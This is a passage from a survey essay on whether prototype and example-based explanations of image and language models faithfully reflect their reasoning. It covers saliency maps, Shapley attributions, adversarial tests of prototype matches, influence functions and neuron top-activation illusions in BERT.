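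The 80% figure overstates how concentrated the influence is. A prototype matches its own training patch perfectly, so the distance between them starts at zero, where the score falls fastest. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.19 is enough to cut the score to a fifth. Blackening a few pixels can therefore remove most of the score while the patch's vector remains fairly close to the prototype.

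Wolf and colleagues found a much wider area of influence using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are pixels, and the winnings are the distance between the image and the prototype. A pixel's share is the average change it makes when added to every possible combination of the others, with missing pixels replaced by a neutral value. Suppose an image had two parts, a head and a wing, and some output was 0 with both missing, 2 with only the head, 1 with only the wing, and 5 with both. The head adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 3. The wing adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2. The two shares sum to 5, the output with both parts present.

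A photograph of 50,176 pixels has far too many combinations to try, so Wolf and colleagues estimate the Shapley values by passing averages and variances through the network in a few runs. They define faithfulness by a set of axioms that Shapley values provably satisfy. For example, a pixel with no influence gets no credit, and the credits add up to the output being explained. Enlarged maps violate both of these axioms. Wolf and colleagues also criticise the family of methods behind relevance propagation, because it can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same outputs.

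When Wolf and colleagues redrew the prototypes using Shapley values, the attribution spread over most of the image. Bird prototypes covered the head and body, and often a lot of background. On chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's enlarged maps had placed almost all the pneumonia prototypes in the background, while the Shapley maps covered parts of the lungs. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret than a neat crop.

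Wolf and colleagues tested both kinds of map by removing the highest-ranked pixels from each prototype's training image and measuring how far the vector moved from the prototype. Removing the pixels chosen by Shapley values had about 1,000 to 8,000 times as much effect. Xu-Darme and colleagues found a much smaller gap between their methods, partly because they measured scores, which register even tiny distances, whereas Wolf and colleagues measured the distances directly. A removal test also suits Shapley values particularly well because they are defined by the effect of removing pixels.

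Like relevance propagation, this method corrects the map for the prototype as well as the one for the test image. Its guarantee holds only for exact Shapley values, which the maps approximate. The method also requires changes to the network, including removing the logarithm from the similarity score. Wolf and colleagues' bird classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average over species) of 72.0%, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of those changes.

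### Encoders with smaller receptive fields

If a cell depends on most of the image, an accurate highlight of its match will cover most of the image. An engineer has to restrict the encoder to get a patch that is both small and accurate.

Carmichael and colleagues did this in a network called PixPNet by cutting off standard encoders before their last layers. They also replaced the enlarged map by calculating the exact receptive field of every cell and assigning the cell's score to all of it, keeping the highest score where fields overlap. No pixel outside the winning cell's field can affect the match. The same calculation gives the true extent of the prototype in its training image, so both pictures are correct in this sense. The map can't rank the pixels within a single receptive field, since they all receive the same score.

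To compare the two maps, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random noise and restored the real pixels one at a time, in the order of each map's ranking. The last two columns show how much of the image they had to restore before the prototype regained its original score. They did not crop the bird photographs.

| Encoder and where it stops | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Restored, enlarged map | Restored, receptive-field map |
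|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rises with the size of the receptive field. The most accurate PixPNet reached 81.8%, but its average receptive field was 100% of the image, so its pictures can't isolate a part of the bird. Reducing the field to about a tenth of the image lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Comparisons with other networks are less clear. Carmichael and colleagues cite a published ProtoPNet accuracy of 80.2%, but that was on photographs cropped to the bird, which makes the task easier. They also found that the code for ProtoPNet and its successors used test-set accuracy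 to guide training, which tends to inflate the older figures.

Their experiments also cast some doubt on relevance propagation. With a shortened ResNet-18, relevance propagation needed 25.4% of the pixels to recover the score, compared with 96.8% for the enlarged map. With a shortened ResNet-50, it needed all of them, slightly more than the enlarged map. So relevance propagation usually improves on the enlarged map, but an engineer would have to check it on each encoder.

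Djoumessi and colleagues went further with Proto-BagNet, which detects drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina. Its encoder has a receptive field of only 33 by 33 pixels, less than half a percent of a 496 by 496 retinal scan. The program shows each prototype, and each matching patch in a patient's scan, at the size of that receptive field.

Djoumessi and colleagues had to change both the encoder and the method of drawing the highlighted patch. When they applied ProtoPNet's percentile rule to their own network, which has a small receptive field, the boxes again surrounded almost the entire retina, because many scattered places matched the prototype.

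They then tested whether the network could classify scans from the displayed patches alone. For each test scan, they masked everything except the five best matches for each of the ten prototypes. Those 50 patches can cover at most 22% of the scan. The network separated healthy from diseased scans almost as well as before, with an AUC (a measure of how well the scores rank diseased scans above healthy ones) of 0.9918 instead of 0.9916. On this task, then, the patches contain nearly all the evidence the network uses.

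However, Proto-BagNet was less sensitive than an ordinary ProtoPNet trained on the same scans. It detected 94.0% of the diseased scans, compared with 99.6%, so it missed about 15 of 248 instead of one. Its accuracy was also lower, at 96.8% compared with 99.8%. Some of the drop may come from other changes that Djoumessi and colleagues made, such as averaging five matches per prototype. Drusen are also a favourable case, because they are small enough to fit inside a 33-pixel patch. A disease that shows in the overall shape of the retina would be much harder to recognise from such patches.

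### Encoding each part on its own

Many newer networks use vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and let every patch exchange information with every other through self-attention. After a few layers, the vector for a patch on a bird's wing can contain information about the bird's head or the background. To measure how much these networks depend on such leakage, Tomczyk and colleagues fed each explained region through the encoder with all other patches removed, and then retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

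| Network (bird photographs) | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The second column alone would exaggerate the problem, because a network trained only on whole images may fail on isolated regions simply because they are unlike its training data. That seems to explain most of PDiscoFormer's loss, since retraining recovered nearly all of it. The other three stayed at least 28 points below their original accuracy even after retraining, so their explained regions alone don't contain enough evidence to support the decisions.

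A second test left the networks unchanged and replaced the pixels of a credited part with the average colour. The four networks still produced between 66% and 84% of the original evidence for that part.

Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, avoids this by design. It divides the bird into six parts, encodes each part separately, and compares the resulting vectors with learned prototypes for each species. Because some evidence depends on the combination of two parts, the network also has a term for each of the 15 pairs, computed from those two parts alone. A species' total score is the exact sum of these terms. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed a part from the image, the effect closely matched the contribution assigned to that part in the explanation, with a rank correlation of 0.94. No competing network exceeded 0.34. Encoding the parts separately lowered accuracy by between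 0.7 and 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same network using full attention.

The guarantee applies once the network has divided the image into parts. The network makes that division using features computed from the whole image, so pixels elsewhere can still affect which patches count as the wing. It also weights each part's term by the share of the bird that the part covers, which depends on the size of the other parts. A part's contribution therefore isn't completely independent of the rest of the image, though these two routes carry much less information than self-attention does.

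IsoPartFormer's guarantee also covers only the location of the highlighted part in the test image. Its prototypes are learned vectors, and no projection step ties each one to a real training patch. The display instead shows the most similar parts from training images of the predicted species. As in proto-lm, these examples are chosen afterwards and play no part in the decision.

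## Does the network mean by similar what a person means?

A box can enclose exactly the pixels the network used and still mislead, because it doesn't show which property of those pixels produced the match. If the box surrounds the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, the match could come from the head's red color, its outline, its feather texture or its contrast with the background.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues proposed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the network and a person should agree on which patches are similar. They reason that when one person explains a decision to another, "this part resembles that one" helps only if the listener finds the parts similar for the same reasons. Otherwise, the listener has to learn the speaker's idea of similarity. With ProtoPNet, that would mean interpreting the output of a deep encoder, which nobody can do.

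This argument depends on the network and a person having the same reasons for judging patches similar, while the condition it supports requires only that they judge the same patches similar. A judge who goes by colour and another who goes by shape would agree on every pair of heads if the red heads were also the only round ones. Agreement on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence of shared reasons, and researchers have had to alter the photographs to learn more.

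### Changes too small to see

In one example from Hoffmann and colleagues, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of another bird of the same species. After the researchers changed the photograph in ways no person would notice, the network still named the right species but matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received.

They then measured how often such changes could move a match to an unrelated place, using 200 bird photographs that the network classified correctly. They also tried adversarial training, a standard defence that trains the network on images altered to cause errors.

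| Encoder | Training | Photographs where a match moved | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

The defence removed more than half of the problem and cost about 20 points of accuracy.

The first two percentages look slightly worse than they are because Hoffmann and colleagues tried each photograph's five strongest prototypes and counted the photograph if any of them moved. If the five attempts were independent, a success rate of 41% per prototype would produce the 93%.

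Both directions of the condition fail here. The network gives a stomach a high score against a head, although no person would call them alike. The stomach also looks the same to a person before and after the change, yet its score is very different. (Hoffmann and colleagues found failures in this second direction with ordinary image compression too.)

### Does this make ordinary explanations unfaithful?

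The explanation of the altered photograph is faithful in one sense. It correctly shows that the vector in the stomach's cell was close to the head prototype and that the resulting score was added to the species' total. But a reader would wrongly infer from it that something about the stomach looks like a head.

Predictions have the same weakness as explanations. When Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the predictions with the same kind of noise, the accuracy of both standard networks fell to zero. They acknowledge that such noise is a known weak spot of neural networks and describe their paper as "a call for caution", not a case against prototypes in general. An attacker has to search for changes like these, so the 99.5% is weak evidence of how often an unaltered photograph gets a misleading explanation.

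A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two patches look alike, so the reader has to compare them and judge. This is usually easy with birds, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't consider the problem severe there. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor might hope to learn from the network what a disease looks like and couldn't easily recognise a nonsensical match.

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two measures that come closer to the ordinary meaning of "similar". Both draw a box of fixed size around a prototype's best match and record which labelled body parts fall inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part falls inside the box in a large enough share of its species' test photographs. If the required share were 80%, a prototype whose box contained the beak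 in 25 of 30 photographs would pass. The stability score is the average share of photographs in which the box contains the same parts before and after noise is added. Huang and colleagues tested both random noise and noise designed to disturb the match, and concluded that the part-prototype networks of the time were not sufficiently interpretable.

They also give a reason to expect the network's judgments of similarity to differ from a person's even without noise. The wings of a chipping sparrow and a field sparrow are almost the same, so a person would say they look alike. But the training objective pushes each prototype away from patches of other species, so a prototype of the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing and not the field sparrow's.

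Stability varies considerably with design. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports stability scores 11% to 23.7% above those of earlier networks, depending on the encoder. *Tell me why* (2025) applies both measures to a newer set of bird images with precise part labels. But neither measure shows whether a prototype that lands on the beak every time, with or without noise, is matching the beak's colour, its shape or its contrast with the sky.

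Mismatches also occur in unaltered photographs. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case from HIVE, a project that tested visual explanations on people, in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look unrelated to a person. In 2025 they still described the gap between computed and human similarity as unresolved. ProtoTree's enlarged maps often mark the wrong pixels, which may explain some of these odd pairs. Similarly, when Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) prepared prototypes for people to judge in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, they noticed that ProtoPNet's rectangles sometimes included parts of the bird when the heatmap highlighted only the background, so the researchers outlined the most active area instead.

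### Altering one property at a time

A more direct way to find out why two patches match is to change one property and see whether the similarity score falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues did this for five properties of bird photographs in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). Their program shifts the hue, reduces the saturation or the contrast, warps the shapes with a wave pattern, or smooths away fine texture while keeping the outlines. They measure a property's importance as the original similarity score minus the altered photograph's score at the same cell.

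Suppose a prototype of a bird's foot scores 4.0 on a photograph. If the score falls to 2.5 when the hue changes and to 3.8 when the shapes warp, hue has an importance of 1.5 and shape 0.2. To describe the prototype in general, the program averages over all the training photographs, giving more weight to those where the prototype scores highly:

importance = Σ (fall in score × original score) / Σ (original score)

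The weighting matters because many photographs don't show the feature. Suppose a second bird's feet are under water, and its score falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. A plain average would put the importance of hue at 0.8, although the second photograph contains no evidence about feet. The weighted average is 1.22.

One of the real prototypes shows a webbed foot, and a person would expect it to match other web-footed birds. Nauta and colleagues found that hue mattered most for this prototype and shape mattered little. They checked this against test photographs of other species that scored highly on it, which showed red feet, not webbed ones. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, but hue mattered much less there, and the closest matches shared dark and light stripes around the eye. A reader who saw that prototype matched to a black-eyed bird might think the network had made a mistake, although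 the stripes would explain the match.

Prototypes that look interchangeable can respond to different visual characteristics. Of four white pelican prototypes that Nauta and colleagues display, one responds mainly to shape and contrast, two to hue and one to texture.

Nauta and colleagues tuned each change to move the encoder's output by the same small distance on average, so that the five properties could be compared. The resulting changes are easy to see but barely affect the encoder's output, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' noise is hard to see but affects the output strongly.

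Nauta and colleagues point out that smoothing the texture can also soften a shape, so the scores don't fully separate the properties. The program also alters the whole photograph, and since a cell can depend on pixels far outside its box, some of the fall may come from changes elsewhere in the image. The researchers reported no significant difference between the importance scores from training and test photographs, but their p-values are tiny, which in the test they used indicates a difference. With 2,000 prototypes, that difference could be statistically significant and still too small to matter. The matching photographs of red feet and striped eyes are better evidence that the method works, though they cover only a few prototypes.

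### Several pictures of one prototype

A reader told that "hue is important" still doesn't know which hue. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues took another approach, ProtoConcepts, which shows several training patches for each prototype so that the reader can look for what the patches have in common.

ProtoConcepts replaces ProtoPNet's prototype, a single point in the latent space, with a ball whose centre and radius are learned in training. Every patch inside the ball gets the same maximum score, while a patch outside gets a score based on its distance from the centre, as before. ProtoConcepts displays training patches from inside the ball, so swapping one for another would leave the score unchanged. That makes them better founded than proto-lm's displayed texts, which are only near the prototype. ProtoConcepts doesn't need the projection step, and it discards any ball that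 contains no training patch.

The results depend on the size of the balls. In one version with 202 prototypes, a small starting radius left only 61 with anything to show, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% when the program removed the others. A slightly larger radius kept 188 prototypes and an accuracy of 85.2%. Balls that are too large take in patches with nothing visible in common. In general, the networks with balls were about as accurate as those without.

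The ruby-throated hummingbird shows how the extra pictures help. ProtoPNet explains its classification of a male with a patch that includes the red throat, and most people would take the redness as the reason. The corresponding ball in ProtoConcepts contains both red and grey throats, all below a grey head and above a white breast, so redness isn't required for a match. Several pictures can rule out a property that varies among them, but they don't show which of the shared properties the network uses. Ten patches that are all grey above and white below may share a texture as well.

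Ma and colleagues tested the display on people recruited online. Participants saw ten bird photographs, each with explanations for the two species the network rated most probable but without the probabilities, and guessed which species the network had chosen. Those who saw ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet (p = 0.003). The ProtoPNet group did no better than chance, even though the display is meant to convey the network's reasoning.

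The improvement is modest, since participants still got nearly four in ten wrong. It also doesn't show that participants identified the right property. More pictures of each species make it easier to judge which one the bird resembles overall, and that alone would help someone guess the network's answer.

### Separating colour from shape

A designer can also build the separation into the network. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) splits the classifier into two branches. One receives the photograph in greyscale and scores shape and texture together. The other receives a coarse colour version and processes each point separately, so it can respond to colours but not to outlines. The network multiplies the two scores at each location. If a head matched a prototype at 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the combined score would be 0.18, and the display would show that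 the colour matched poorly.

Pach and colleagues tested how much each network relied on colour by rotating the hues of the bird photographs without changing their brightness.

| Network | Accuracy, original colours | Accuracy, altered hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

PIP-Net lost 31 points, so many of its matches must have depended on colour, though the patches it displays don't show which ones. The greyscale branch lost nothing because its input hardly changed. It still receives some information about colour through brightness, since yellow turns into a light grey and blue into a dark one.

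The comparison can also be used to identify tasks where colour is irrelevant. Adding the colour branch raised accuracy by 1.4 points on birds and 1.7 on flowers but made no difference on cars, where the same car model comes in many colours.

Pach and colleagues ran a similar guessing test, with 30 people per network answering ten questions each. Participants were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net (p = 0.044). Both networks had classified every photograph in the test correctly, so a participant could score well by recognising the bird's true species without understanding either network. LucidPPN leaves shape and texture mixed together, which Pach and colleagues list as its main limitation. Nauta and colleagues found that texture was among the properties whose importance varied most between prototypes.

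### Automatic measures of resemblance

Testing people is slow, so recent work has looked for substitutes. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) propose a classifier that explains its output with whole training images. They rate those images with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures that estimate how alike two pictures look to a person. They also train the network with only broad category labels, then check whether the images it retrieves belong to the same narrower category as the input. Averaged over five image collections, their network scored 17% better than an earlier one, ProtoPFormer, on visual similarity and more than twice as high on the narrower categories.

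The second measure is more informative because it shows that the latent space has captured distinctions people recognise. LPIPS and DISTS compare the finished pictures but don't show why the network retrieved them, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they measure plausibility. A network that matched birds by the branches behind them could still score well if birds on similar branches tended to look alike.

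### A zero that counts against zero

Even when a prototype looks right and matches the right images, a reader may misunderstand its role in the decision. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) report a clear case in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*. Their networks were based on Li and colleagues' digit classifier and kept its decoder. One network had four prototypes and separated handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy.

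The network's fourth prototype was clearly a zero. The 12 test images closest to it were also well-formed zeros, and the network classified all of them correctly. But García-Cuesta and colleagues converted the prototype's weights into shares and found that 66% went to the class "others". Being close to this prototype therefore counted as evidence against an image being a zero, and the other prototypes had to outweigh it. The share is only moderately above the neutral 50%, but it favors the opposite class from the one a reader would assume.

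Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much a clear picture of a prototype proves. They filled a network's prototypes with random numbers, froze them, and trained only the rest of the network. It was about as accurate as before, and the decoder still drew sharp digits. Since the prototypes had learned nothing, the sharpness must have come from the encoder and decoder adapting to them.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network's measure of similarity matches a person's, either. Baniecki and Biecek showed in *Birds look like cars* (2025) that a bird classifier could be 85% accurate even when its explanations used pictures of cars.

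The Madrid networks learn which class each prototype supports, whereas ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to a species and starts it with a positive weight. This makes a reversal less likely but still possible. Huang and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's last training stage turns some of these weights negative, so that a strong match with a species' own prototype lowers that species' total. A display that showed the patches and similarity scores without the weights would make such a match look like evidence for the species.

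## Do examples chosen after training show how an ordinary model works?

Most models contain no prototypes, so an engineer who wants to explain such a model with examples has to choose them after training. The choice can be based on the training data alone, the model's latent space, the training process, or a single unit inside the model. However they are chosen, the examples play no part in computing the output, so a reader needs some other reason to think they show how the model works.

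In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement for faithfulness. They ranked the training examples by relevance to an input, first with the trained model and then with an untrained one that had random weights. The two models work differently, so a method that ranks the examples in nearly the same order for both must be ignoring the model.

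They added two tests of plausibility. The first checks whether the top-ranked example belongs to the class that the model predicted. For the second, they randomly merged the original classes into two new ones, so that cats and frogs might share a label, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. The table gives averages over their image, text and tabular datasets. A gradient here measures how the error on one example would change with each of the model's weights.

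| How the method compares examples | Ranking depends on the model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Distance over all hidden layers | Not reliably | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Angle between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

### Examples chosen from the data alone

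A procedure that picks a typical member of a class from the data alone will pick the same one for every model. A network that recognises sparrows by their heads would get the same typical sparrow as one that recognises them by their wings. This procedure always fails the random-weights test because it ignores the model, and so does choosing examples by the distance between raw inputs. Yet choosing by raw distance found an example of the same original class slightly more often than choosing by distance in the last hidden layer, so an explanation with no connection to the model can look just as sensible as one that depends on it.

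A typical example can still support a claim about the data. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that people checking a model need to know which features matter, where the decision boundary lies, and whether the training data are dense around the input. They argue that prototypes answer the last question and also confirm that the model is interpolating between known examples, not extrapolating from spurious correlations. An example chosen from the data alone can't confirm this. It can show that a loan applicant resembles many earlier ones, but a model can apply a spurious rule to common cases as easily as to rare ones. The example would be a faithful explanation only if the model classified inputs by comparing them with it, as Li and colleagues' digit network does with its prototypes.

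### Neighbours in the latent space

An ordinary network also turns its input into a vector, and its later layers depend only on that vector. Two inputs with identical vectors therefore get identical outputs. Inputs with similar vectors usually get similar outputs, although later layers can magnify a small difference. A nearest neighbour can thus faithfully show which training example the network represents most like the input at that layer, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything from that example.

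Plain distance counts every number in the vector equally, even if the output depends on only a few of them. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) addresses this by pairing a network with a nearest-neighbour model, its "twin", which uses the same training data. The network makes the predictions, and the twin finds examples to explain them, using information from the network about which features mattered.

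In the simplest case, the twin multiplies each number in the latent vector by its weight for the predicted class, which gives that number's contribution to the class's score. Suppose the vector has two numbers, with weights of 0.1 and 5. An input with the vector (4, 1) then has contributions of 0.4 and 5. One training example has the vector (4, 0), with contributions of 0.4 and 0, and another has (1, 1), with contributions of 0.1 and 5. If the vectors are compared directly, (4, 0) is closer to the input, at a distance of 1 rather than 3. If the contributions are compared, (1, 1) is closer, at a distance of 0.3 rather than 5. The twin therefore picks (1, 1), which matches the input on the number that contributed most to the score. For networks with more layers after the latent vector, Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with DeepLIFT, a method that works backwards from the output.

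They tested the twins by letting the nearest neighbour predict the class and counting how often it agreed with the network. Across five image tests, agreement averaged 84.9% with plain distance and 99.6% with contributions. In the test where plain distance did worst, using contributions raised agreement from 70.5% to 98.4%.

Two details of the test make these figures less impressive. First, Kenny and Keane removed the training cases that the network had misclassified, and they report that agreement was lower with those cases included, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Second, the program calculates contributions for the class that the network has already predicted, so the search for neighbours depends on the network's answer. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) notes that this weighting has the effect of finding neighbours that the network puts in the same class, so some of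 the agreement results from the method itself.

Even without that advantage, agreement would show only that the twin gives the same answers as the network. Rudin raises this objection to explaining one model with another. Kenny and Keane themselves describe their approach as "much closer to justification than transparency".

In one of their examples, the network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin retrieved three training images of zeros that look like sixes. Keane and Kenny (2019) say in a companion overview, *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, that the network made the mistake because it had trained on such images. That is plausible, but the images' closeness to the 6 in the latent space can't establish it. To test it, an engineer would have to remove those zeros, retrain the network and see whether it still misread the 6.

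### The same output for different reasons

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, use agreement between outputs as a measure of fidelity in ProtoScore, their benchmark for prototype explanations. ProtoScore assigns each input to a prototype, converts the prototype from a latent vector back into an ordinary input, and runs it through the model. Fidelity is the share of inputs that get the same predicted class as their prototype:

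fidelity = (number of inputs whose predicted class matches their prototype's) / (number of inputs)

The benchmark was designed for prototype networks with a latent space, but its formula uses only outputs, so an engineer could apply it to an ordinary model and any set of examples.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if the applicant earns less than £20,000 or has missed more than three payments. Ann earns £15,000 and has missed no payments. Bob earns £60,000 and has missed five. The model refuses both, so Bob counts as a perfectly faithful prototype for Ann, but his case would mislead her about why the bank refused her. Changing both inputs in the same way would expose the difference. For example, if both incomes rose by £10,000, the model would accept Ann but still refuse Bob.

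Prototypes can get a perfect fidelity score without being representative of the data. A model that gave every input the same output would get a fidelity of 1 with any prototypes. Monke and colleagues trained ten models on recordings of heartbeats, and three of them scored 1.00 on fidelity but 0.00 on a measure of how many clusters in the data had a representative prototype. In these three models, every prototype lay further from the centre of its cluster than the average member did, yet the model always gave the prototype and its inputs the same class.

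Nearest neighbours have the same problem with Hanawa and colleagues' merged classes. When cats and frogs share a label, a frog with the same output as a cat can be used to explain it. Only 63.1% of neighbours in the last hidden layer came from the input's original class, even though Hanawa and colleagues had confirmed that their networks captured the differences between the original classes. The shared output doesn't rule out that the network had different reasons for the two images, but a mismatch in original class doesn't prove that it did, since the network may have used something that cats and frogs have in common.

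### Estimating the effect of removing an example

The case of the misread 6 did not show how the output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Influence functions estimate this from the finished model, because retraining a large model once for every example would take far too long.

Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training values. If those values are 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. Retraining without the 9 would lower the prediction to 3. An influence function instead calculates how fast the prediction starts to fall as the weight on the 9 is reduced. Extending that rate until the weight reaches zero gives an estimate of 3.67. With a thousand training values, the estimate and the true result would be almost identical.

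For a neural network, the influence of a training example z on the error for an input z′ is

I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g is the gradient of the error and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The term H⁻¹ g(z) estimates the direction in which the weights would move if z were absent, and g(z′) converts that movement into a change in the error on z′. A large positive value means that removing z would make the model worse on z′.

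If the estimate matched the result of retraining, the explanation would be faithful to how training led to the model's output, but it still wouldn't describe the steps the model takes when it runs. In deep networks, the estimate often doesn't match. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) attributes much of the error to the formula's assumptions that the retrained model starts from the finished model's weights and that training has reached an optimal solution. Basu and colleagues, as summarised in *IMU* (2025), found that accuracy also varied with a network's depth, width and regularization, and that the estimates were often brittle.

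Retraining is noisy, because a new random start or a different order of the data also changes the model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compares the predicted effect of removing single examples with the actual effect of retraining without them. The correlation was close to 0 for individual runs but approached 90% when the researchers averaged over hundreds of runs. They used a related method that differentiates through the steps of training, so this result doesn't validate the formula above. It does show that single examples can have a predictable average effect across many possible models, but a user wants an explanation of one particular model.

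Researchers checking language models have mostly tested whether the top-ranked documents contain the fact the model reproduced. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such study, by Ruis and colleagues, supporting documents appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. In another, by Chang and colleagues, an influence method was worse than ordinary keyword search at finding documents that state the fact. Neither result settles whether the influence estimates are faithful, because a model can learn a fact from documents that don't state it outright.

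Sindlinger and colleagues trained models in pairs, on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model in each pair was trained on the whole corpus, and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as reflexive pronouns. If only the model trained on the whole corpus prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it must have learned the preference from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On average the influential examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method.

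Even a perfect estimate of how removing a single example would change the model could miss the sentences the model learned from. If thousands of training sentences contain reflexive pronouns, removing any one of them would barely change the model, although removing them all would change it a great deal.

The low score for influence functions in Hanawa and colleagues' table has a different cause. The method kept returning the same few training examples, whatever the input, because their gradients were unusually large. Comparing only the angles between gradients fixes this and gives much more plausible examples. But the size of a gradient is part of the estimated effect of removing an example, so the angle alone doesn't estimate that effect. An example from another class isn't necessarily a mistake either, because removing an odd picture of a dog could change how a network classifies a cat.

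### The inputs that activate one unit most

Researchers also use examples to explain a single unit of a network. They find the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. The list accurately records the unit's strongest activations, but the common property explains the unit faithfully only if it also predicts the unit's activation on other inputs. The unit can explain the model's output only if it affects that output.

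In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the property shared by a neuron's top examples can depend on which texts the researcher searches. They started with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. The model was the same each time, but a researcher who searched only the Quora questions might naturally have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

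To see how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They picked neurons at random and took the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection.

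| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Two people could see the patterns, but the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four collections. The sample was small, with 25 sets of neuron sentences in total. Still, random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced clear patterns just as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples isn't evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

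Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify which collection most sentences came from using BERT's vectors, so the collections occupy different regions of the latent space. Second, sentences close together in that space tend to share a topic. If the sentences were spread over a map and a neuron measured how far east each one lies, the easternmost questions might all come from a cluster about songs and the easternmost Wikipedia sentences from a cluster about dates, even though "east" means neither. Third, people are quick to see patterns. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set of sentences, and another only 0.56.

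A few unusual sentences made the illusion stronger. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

They also found that some directions have a stable meaning. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. The frequency rose steadily in all four collections for 0.8% of pairs and fell steadily in all four for another 0.8%, far more than chance would produce. These trends appear across the whole range of activation, so someone who reads only the top ten sentences could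 easily miss them.

Later researchers have tried to guard against the illusion by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote a particular next word. Its top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large, mixed text collection. The paper argues that these neurons are more likely to behave consistently than those in BERT, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

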